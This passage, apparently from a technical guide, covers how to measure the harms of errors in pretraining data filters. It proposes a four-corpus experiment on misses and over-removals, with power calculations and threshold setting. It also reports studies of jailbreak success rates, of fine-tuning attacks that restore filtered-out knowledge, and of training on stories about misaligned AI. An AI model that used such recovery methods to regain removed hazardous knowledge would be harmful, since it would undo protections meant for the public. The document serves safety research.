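Masking doesn't always withhold a document completely. If a masked document shares a training window with other text, the model can still use it as context for predicting that text. Rathi and Radford warn that a model may develop useful representations of masked tokens this way. Minder and colleagues' pipeline avoided this problem because it put each flagged document alone in its window. Nothing in the window counted toward the loss, so the model could learn nothing from it, but processing it still took computing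 time.

Their comparison is close to a withholding experiment, because an audit with a stronger model found that the scorer had mostly flagged harmless text. They tested models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and instruction following. Scores were broadly similar for all five training methods at both sizes, before and after post-training. All five models also refused harmless but sensitive-sounding requests at similar rates.

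Filtering changed resistance to attack less than post-training did. At the smaller size, attacks succeeded between 13.9% and 19.4% of the time on all five models, so the filtered and unfiltered models can't have differed by more than 5.5 points. When Minder and colleagues replaced the post-training answers written to match their set of values with the original answers, attacks succeeded between 35.1% and 43.7% of the time. On a test of following those values, the smaller filtered model scored 30% and the unfiltered one scored 26%, compared with 25% for guessing. With 678 questions, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

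Post-training also had a large effect on refusals. SafeLM, a model that Maini and colleagues trained on filtered and rewritten web text, refused 33.2% of harmless requests with its original post-training. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to the same base model, the rate was 17.3%. A developer who attributed the whole 33.2% to lost pretraining text would have greatly overestimated the effect of over-removal.

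The similar capability scores suggest that wrongly withholding this particular text did little harm to general capability, even without replacement data. That may be because much of it, such as the search-engine spam, was nearly worthless. Losing the chemical safety sheets would also barely affect scores on general tests. A weapons filter that wrongly removes biology textbooks could do much more damage per token, so the result is a poor guide to the damage from over-removal in such a filter.

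Minder and colleagues also didn't train a model with random text withheld, so the comparison can't show whether the flagged documents were less useful than average. The effect of losing a random 5.5% of the data might have been just as hard to detect. They already had most of what this control needs, because their main method used a random sample of benign documents with as many tokens as the flagged ones, each alone in its window. Masking the loss on that sample instead would have produced a model with the same amount of text withheld in the same format.

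In one of their smaller experiments, not training on the flagged documents did make the model worse at following the written values. With their main method, the smaller model learned from both the flagged documents and the comments inserted into them, and scored 37% on the test of following those values. When they masked the loss on the flagged documents but still trained on the comments, the score was close to the unfiltered model's 26%. The model apparently needed to learn from the documents to benefit from the comments. The flagged set mixed harmful text with a larger amount of harmless text, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two the model needed. Masking only the documents that a stronger model had judged harmless would answer that.

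## Designing an experiment around the threshold

A developer can combine injection and withholding in one experiment on the errors that a real filter makes near its threshold. The developer relabels documents that score just below and just above the threshold, to find the misses below it and the over-removals above it. The developer then trains otherwise identical models on four versions of the corpus:

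| Training set | Known misses | Known over-removals |
|---|---|---|
| Current filter | Kept | Removed |
| Misses removed | Removed | Removed |
| Over-removals restored | Kept | Restored |
| Both repairs | Removed | Restored |

No published study appears to have run this full design, and a search found only studies that used parts of it. Minder and colleagues relabeled documents with a stronger model and trained on matched batches, Chen and colleagues matched the number of training examples, and Friedrich and colleagues tested several doses. Shilov and colleagues varied the two error rates independently, but their errors were random, whereas a real scorer's errors cluster in certain kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues used a real scorer for their four combinations of filters, but switching filters changed both error rates at once.

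### What each comparison measures

Every model is run on a test of harmful knowledge or behavior and a set of capability tests. The effect of the misses is the difference in scores between the "current filter" and "misses removed" models, and the effect of the over-removals is the difference between the "current filter" and "over-removals restored" models.

The developer needs to test both harm and capability in each comparison, since either type of error can affect either score. The net harm of a miss is the harm it adds minus the value of any capability it adds, using the developer's exchange rate between the two.

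The set with both repairs shows whether the effects of the two types of error depend on each other. A hazardous protocol may add little danger to a model trained on too little biology to interpret it, so restoring harmless biology could make each remaining miss more dangerous. Restored textbooks could also contain some of the same facts as the missed documents, which would make each miss matter less. To check, the developer measures the effect of removing the misses with and without the over-removed text. If the two results agree, their average is a more precise estimate than either. If they differ, the harm from a miss depends on how much harmless text the filter removes, and the developer should measure it again after any large change in the threshold.

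The same model also shows how much a better scorer could help near the threshold. If that model barely outperforms the one trained with the current filter, improving the scorer in that range isn't worth much.

### Finding the errors near the threshold

The near-threshold band should include every document that would switch between being kept and removed under a realistic change in the threshold. The developer divides the band into narrow score ranges and relabels a random sample from each to estimate how the share of harmful text changes with the score. The developer later uses these shares to convert the error costs into a threshold. Building the four training sets takes many more labels, because the developer has to find enough individual misses and over-removals to change the models' test scores.

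Whoever relabels the documents shouldn't see the harm scores or know which side of the threshold each document fell on, since either could influence the new labels. If the filter removes a whole document because of one high-scoring chunk, the new label should also apply to the whole document.

When harmful documents are rare, even an accurate labeler will label many harmless ones as harmful. Suppose the band below the threshold has a million documents, 2% of them harmful, and the labeler recognizes 90% of the harmful ones but labels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The documents it labels harmful will then include 18,000 that are harmful and 9,800 that aren't. If the harmless ones have no effect, the estimated damage per harmful document will be about a third too low. The developer can correct this by having experts check a random sample of the documents labeled harmful and dividing the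 estimate by the share that really are.

Mistakes above the threshold are rarer but can do more damage. Suppose the band there also has a million documents, 3% of them harmful, and the same labeler sorts them. The developer restores 960,300 harmless documents and, by mistake, 3,000 harmful ones. If keeping a harmful document does 50 times as much damage as losing a harmless one, those 3,000 do as much damage as losing 150,000 harmless documents. As in a withholding experiment, the developer could mistake this damage for an effect of the harmless text.

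Language models also give inconsistent judgments. Minder and colleagues used one to judge the quality of comments they had inserted into documents, and revised its instructions about 50 times to bring it closer to their human reviewers. By the end, it agreed with the reviewers about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.37 to 0.55, but it could vary by about 0.13 between runs with identical instructions. Judging harm is a different task, so the error rate could be higher or lower. A developer can measure it by having the model label part of the sample twice and comparing both sets of labels with experts' labels.

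Experts will still disagree about some documents. The developer can treat these the same way in all four sets, but the experiment will then measure only clear errors. If disputed documents make up much of the band, a fifth training set that changes only those documents would be more informative.

### Keeping the four runs alike

All four models should train on the same number of tokens and, as far as possible, on the same documents in the same order. One way to do this is to give each relabeled document a fixed place in the training sequence. In each version of the corpus, that place holds either the document or replacement text of the same length.

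Minder and colleagues used a similar arrangement, giving each document selected for comments its own training window. This took extra compute, because these windows made up 19.4% of the total and were on average about half empty. Replacement text of matching length would avoid much of that waste, but the developer would still have to prevent documents from serving as context for their neighbors.

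The replacement text should come from the same source that the developer plans to use for the final model, since how much an over-removal hurts the model depends on what replaces the removed document. The developer also has to check this text for harmful documents, because otherwise replacing known misses could put new ones into the training data.

The rest of the training data should also match the planned recipe. Tice and colleagues found that when they added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, filtering out other discussion of AI helped only slightly more. When they added those documents in a short extra stage after midtraining, filtering did not help. A developer who measured the harm from misses without the synthetic documents would overestimate it for a model trained with them.

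Matching the order of documents doesn't eliminate chance differences. Two models with the same starting weights diverge from the first document that differs, and some of the later difference can be accidental. The developer therefore needs to repeat the whole set of four runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the data order.

### How large a difference the tests can detect

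If the margin of ±0.4 points that Chen and colleagues report for WMDP is the standard error for each model, the standard error of the difference between two models is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57 points. Their measured scores must then differ by about 1.96 × 0.57, or 1.1 points, to be significantly different at the 5% level. If the true difference is 1.1 points, the experiment has about a 50% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the true difference has to be about 1.6 points.

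This calculation leaves out variation between seeds. Suppose scores also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The table gives the smallest significant difference for a comparison of two models and for the average of the two comparisons in the four-set design.

| Source of noise | Standard error per training set | Two models compared | Average of both comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
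| Test only | 0.40 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Test and seeds, one run per set | 0.57 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Test and seeds, four runs per set | 0.45 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |

Additional runs reduce only the seed variation, so the developer needs more questions to reduce the noise from the test. One of the WMDP tests that O'Brien and colleagues used has 868 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points at 35% accuracy. Two models would have to differ by about 4.5 points on that test for the developer to distinguish the difference from noise.

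Both models answer the same questions, so the developer can measure the difference in their accuracy more precisely by comparing them question by question. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the 868 questions, the standard error of that difference falls from 2.3 points to 1.5, and a difference of about 3 points is enough to tell the models apart.

Few filtering errors have a detectable effect on their own, so the developer has to change a lot of text. Suppose that 100 million tokens of misses raise the harmful score by 0.5 points and 100 million tokens of over-removals lower the capability score by 0.01 points. To change each score by 1.1 points, the developer has to remove about 220 million tokens of misses and restore about 11 billion tokens of over-removals. The two changes can differ in size because the developer can divide each effect by the number of tokens changed.

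If documents average 1,000 tokens and 2% of those in the band below the threshold are harmful, finding 220 million tokens of misses requires relabeling about 11 million documents. Finding the over-removals requires relabeling about 11 million more, if nearly all the documents above the threshold are harmless. Relabeling all 22 million is feasible. Minder and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter model to write comments on 51.4 million documents in about 13,000 GPU-hours. At that speed, the relabeling would take about 5,600 GPU-hours, well below the roughly 15,000 that O'Brien and colleagues needed for one full training run.

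A band with that many documents may extend far from the threshold, so the average damage across it may differ from the marginal damage at the threshold. Extra training sets with smaller doses can show how the damage varies. Removing a random half of the misses tests whether the damage levels off or keeps growing as the dose rises, and removing only the misses closest to the threshold tests whether borderline documents do less damage than lower-scoring ones. If the developer has more text than the training budget allows, misses from the unused text can raise the dose above its natural amount without repeating documents.

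### Testing before and after post-training

Post-training can shrink or reverse the effect of a miss, as the experiments with toxic text and stories about misaligned AI showed. The developer should therefore test all four base models, give each the same post-training, and test them again. For a chatbot, the developer should use the later results to set the threshold, because people will use the post-trained model. If the misses made no difference to the chatbot, the earlier results can show whether they changed the base model and post-training removed the difference.

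Some effects of post-training don't last either. When Minder and colleagues further trained their finished chat models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. With 3,000 safety examples mixed into the same training, the rate was about 2%. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer should also test all four versions after ordinary fine-tuning.

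An attacker who can download the model may train it on the text the filter removed. Rathi and Radford simulated this by fine-tuning filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They chose each model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to reach that point in the fewest steps. Compared with a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after training, the document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as many tokens at the largest size, and the model trained with medical tokens hidden needed 13 times as many.

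The same measurement could reveal damage that an ordinary test would not detect. Two models might both score near chance on hazardous questions, but the one trained on more of the harmful documents that the filter missed might recover the knowledge with half as much fine-tuning.

### From four scores to a threshold

In this invented example, the developer does one training run with 280 million tokens of misses removed and another with 20 billion tokens of over-removals restored. Higher scores are worse for harmful behavior and better for capability.

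| Training set | Harmful behavior | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 12.1 | 58.0 |
| Misses removed | 10.6 | 58.1 |
| Over-removals restored | 11.9 | 60.1 |
| Both repairs | 10.6 | 60.0 |

Removing the misses lowers the harmful score by 1.5 points when the over-removed text is absent and by 1.3 when it is present, an average of 1.4 points, or 0.5 points per 100 million tokens. Restoring the over-removals raises capability by 2.1 points with the misses present and 1.9 without them, an average of 2.0 points, or 0.01 points per 100 million tokens. The other changes are much smaller than the noise, so the developer treats them as zero.

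If a point of harmful behavior matters as much as a point of capability, the cost formula gives

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) = 0.0196

The filter should therefore remove documents with at least about a 2% chance of being harmful. If a point of harmful behavior counts a tenth as much, the cost of a miss falls to 0.05 and the threshold rises to 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17%.

With a standard error of 0.4 points from the test and 0.4 from the choice of seed, the 1.4-point effect has a 95% margin of about ±1.1 points. The damage per 100 million tokens of misses could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 points:

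| Damage per 100 million tokens of misses | Threshold, equal weights | Threshold, harm counts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 2% | 17% |
| 0.9 points | 1% | 10% |

The estimate for over-removals is also uncertain, with an interval from about 0.0045 to 0.0155 points per 100 million tokens. With misses fixed at 0.5 points and equal weights, that range puts the threshold between 0.9% and 3%.

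The developer then uses the relabeled samples to convert the probability into a filter score. Suppose 6% of the text is harmful at the current threshold of 0.5, and 2% is harmful at a score of 0.3. With equal weights, the best estimate supports lowering the threshold to 0.3. These percentages should be calculated by token, because the damage from each error is measured per token.

But the interval of 1% to 9% includes the current 6%, so the developer can't yet be confident that lowering the threshold is right. With four runs per set and the same average effect, the interval for the damage from misses would narrow to about 0.19 to 0.81 points. If the estimate for over-removals is right, the threshold would then be between about 1.2% and 5%, which is entirely below 6%, so lowering it would be the better choice. The marginal damage from each type of error may change as the threshold changes,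 so the developer should train one more model at the new threshold and check that it does better.

### Small proxy models

Twelve training runs, enough for three seeds per set, would take about 184,000 GPU-hours at the model size O'Brien and colleagues used. Many teams would instead train smaller models and assume the results carry over to larger ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested that assumption with 23 versions of a training corpus. They varied the sources, the removal of duplicates and, in six versions, the balance between high-scoring and low-scoring web text, which is similar to varying a filter's threshold. They trained small models of 70 to 125 million parameters on each version and ranked the versions by the models' loss. They compared these rankings with those from larger models of up to a billion parameters,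 whose training settings they had tuned separately for each version.

At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. Raising the learning rate slightly reversed the order of two dataset versions that differed only in how strictly duplicates had been removed. When the small models trained at learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92. Wang and colleagues recommend rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, which are 10 to 100 times lower than normal.

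They explain the improvement by approximating the effect of one training step. With very small steps, the change in a model's test loss depends mostly on whether the training text and the test text push its parameters in the same direction. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters and can change the ranking.

This method predicts which dataset is better, but the cost formula also requires the size of the difference. A correct ranking of the four training sets would show that misses are harmful, but not whether the threshold should be 1% or 10%. Models trained at such low learning rates also learn little, so they would probably score near chance on a test of hazardous knowledge. The developer would have to measure the models' loss on hazardous text instead.

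The effects may also grow with scale. The comments that Minder and colleagues inserted throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and by 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. If the damage from misses grows with scale faster than the damage from over-removals, experiments on small models will lead a developer to set the threshold too high.

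*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that small-model experiments can't establish on their own that their results transfer to larger models, so someone has to check with larger runs. It cites a project that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but reports that such predictions often fail when the composition of the training data changes, as it does when a filter removes documents.

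A reasonable compromise is to run all four sets at three small sizes and see whether the ratio of the two costs, which determines the threshold, stays stable. The developer can then check the trend with one group of runs at a larger size.

### Changing only the annealing data

Another way to save compute is to train one model through most of pretraining, copy it, and use a different version of the data for each copy during annealing. Annealing is a small part of training, so four copies take little more compute than one full run.

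König and colleagues call this a proxy treatment and warn that it may measure a different effect from the one the researcher wants. Privacy researchers, for example, often fine-tune a finished model on private text several times and then test whether it leaks that text. This overestimates leakage from pretraining, where a model usually sees each document once and forgets most of the early ones.

Minder and colleagues directly compared early and late changes by training one model with their comments throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only in the last stage. The late comments made the model at least as resistant to attack as the early ones did. But they didn't help in the moral dilemmas, where the larger model with early comments did 19 points better. A test confined to annealing would therefore have given the wrong answer about moral choices, even though it would have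 been right about attacks.

A change late in training can also exaggerate an effect, as it did for the documents about misaligned AI that Tice and colleagues added. For hazardous knowledge, an annealing test would probably underestimate the total damage from misses, so no simple correction works for every case. An annealing experiment is most useful for choosing a separate threshold for the annealing data, because it then measures the effect of the change the developer plans to make.

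Fine-tuning a finished model takes even less compute. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edit a harmless dataset in four ways, fine-tune models on each version with the same settings, and compare how much misalignment each version adds. A developer could compare misses and over-removals this way, but with the same risk of mistaking the effects of fine-tuning for those of pretraining.

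The measure of misalignment in that experiment also counts any improvement as zero, which makes small harms hard to estimate. If an error has no real effect, random noise will raise the score in some runs and lower it in others. A developer should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero makes the error look harmful on average.

### Estimates from a single training run

Some methods try to estimate the effect of training documents without training a second model. König and colleagues describe one, called regression discontinuity, that uses an arbitrary cutoff. Items just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes there probably comes from being on one side of it. Researchers have used this method to study which word fragments a model's vocabulary includes.

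A filter's threshold is a similar cutoff. After training, the developer could compare the model's loss on documents just below the threshold, which it trained on, with its loss on those just above, which it didn't. This comparison takes little compute, but it measures how well the model learned those particular documents, not how training on them changed its score on a test of hazardous knowledge. The model may also predict the removed documents better because it trained on similar ones, which would make the difference look too small.

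Influence functions estimate how one training document changes a model's output. The calculation uses gradients, which show how small changes to each of the model's parameters would change its loss on a given text. If g_test is the gradient for a test question, g_doc is the gradient for a training document and H describes the curvature of the training loss, the document's influence is

g_test · H⁻¹ · g_doc

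A document has a large influence if learning from it moves the model in a direction that matters for the question. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these approximations against retraining. They removed all the sentences they could find that had a certain grammatical pattern, or that linked the two parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained one model with those sentences and one without. For test items that only the first model got right, they checked whether the influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

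For one type of grammar, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target pattern, but for another at most 30% did. For facts, the best figures were 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. When one of the better approximations ranked Wikipedia sentences, about two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. Many of those sentences may still have helped the model, since it can learn that a name is a likely answer from text that doesn't state the fact.

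Influence functions did worst on facts and methods, which make up most of hazardous knowledge. They could lead a developer to documents that merely name a dangerous agent rather than those that explain how to make it. The evidence comes only from small models trained with one seed, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that influence functions pick up more abstract relationships in larger models.

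Their retraining results also suggest that the developer should look at the four-set experiment's results by topic as well as the overall score. Removing the sentences that supported each Wikipedia fact only lowered accuracy on those facts from 20.5% to 17.3%, and the model got some other facts right for the first time. Warsaw was mostly gone from the training data, for example, so it no longer competed with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. In a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, removing text about one agent could also make questions about another easier.

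Influence scores also can't be used in the cost formula as they are. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that for neural networks they describe how a model responds when a sentence gets more weight, which doesn't directly predict what happens if the model trains without it. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescaled all gradients to the same length to keep a few extreme ones from dominating, so their scores can rank documents, but the sum of those scores isn't measured in test points.

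Adding up individual influence scores can also understate the effect of removing redundant documents. If a thousand documents explain the same technique, each may have an influence near zero, yet removing all of them could eliminate the model's knowledge of it.

Influence functions may be more useful for deciding which documents to relabel first. A developer can test this by splitting the known misses into a high-influence half and a low-influence half, with equal numbers of tokens, and training two models, each without one of the halves. If removing the high-influence half lowers the harmful score much more than removing the other half, the rankings are informative, and the developer can use them to look for the most damaging misses.
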